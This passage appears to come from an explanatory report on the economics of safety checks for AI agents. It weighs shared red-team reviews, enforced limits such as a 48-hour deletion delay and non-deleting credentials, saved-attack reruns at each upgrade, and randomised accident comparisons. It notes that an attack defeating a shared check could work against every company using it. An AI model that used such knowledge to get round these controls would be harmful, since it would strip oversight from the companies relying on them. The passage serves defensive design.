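At $2,000 a day, the two experts in this example would cost $40,000. Shared among 800 companies, that is $50 each, but a company with its own custom-built check would have to pay all of it. Such a company also couldn't run the randomised comparison alone. It would do better to buy a check that many others use, or to rely on limits that are cheap to verify, such as a credential that can't delete anything. However, an attack that defeats a shared check may work against every company that uses it.

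Even a shared plan would be expensive to repeat in full for every new model, but much of the work doesn't need repeating. A database host enforces the 48-hour delay in the same way whichever model sends the command, so a short automatic test can confirm that it still works. The developer can also rerun its saved attacks and adaptive program overnight. It could bring the experts back if those results get worse or if the new model has new abilities or tools. It could also bring them back once a year regardless, because the program may miss the same attacks that the developer would.

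The developer can repeat the accident comparison at each upgrade by giving the new model to a random half of the companies and leaving the rest on the old one for a month. As before, 1,430 tasks per company are enough, because the number that can detect a fall from two restorations per 10,000 to one can also detect a rise from one to two. The drawback is that half the companies wait a month for the better model. If the old model has a serious security flaw, the developer should upgrade everyone at once, even though it will then learn less about accidents.
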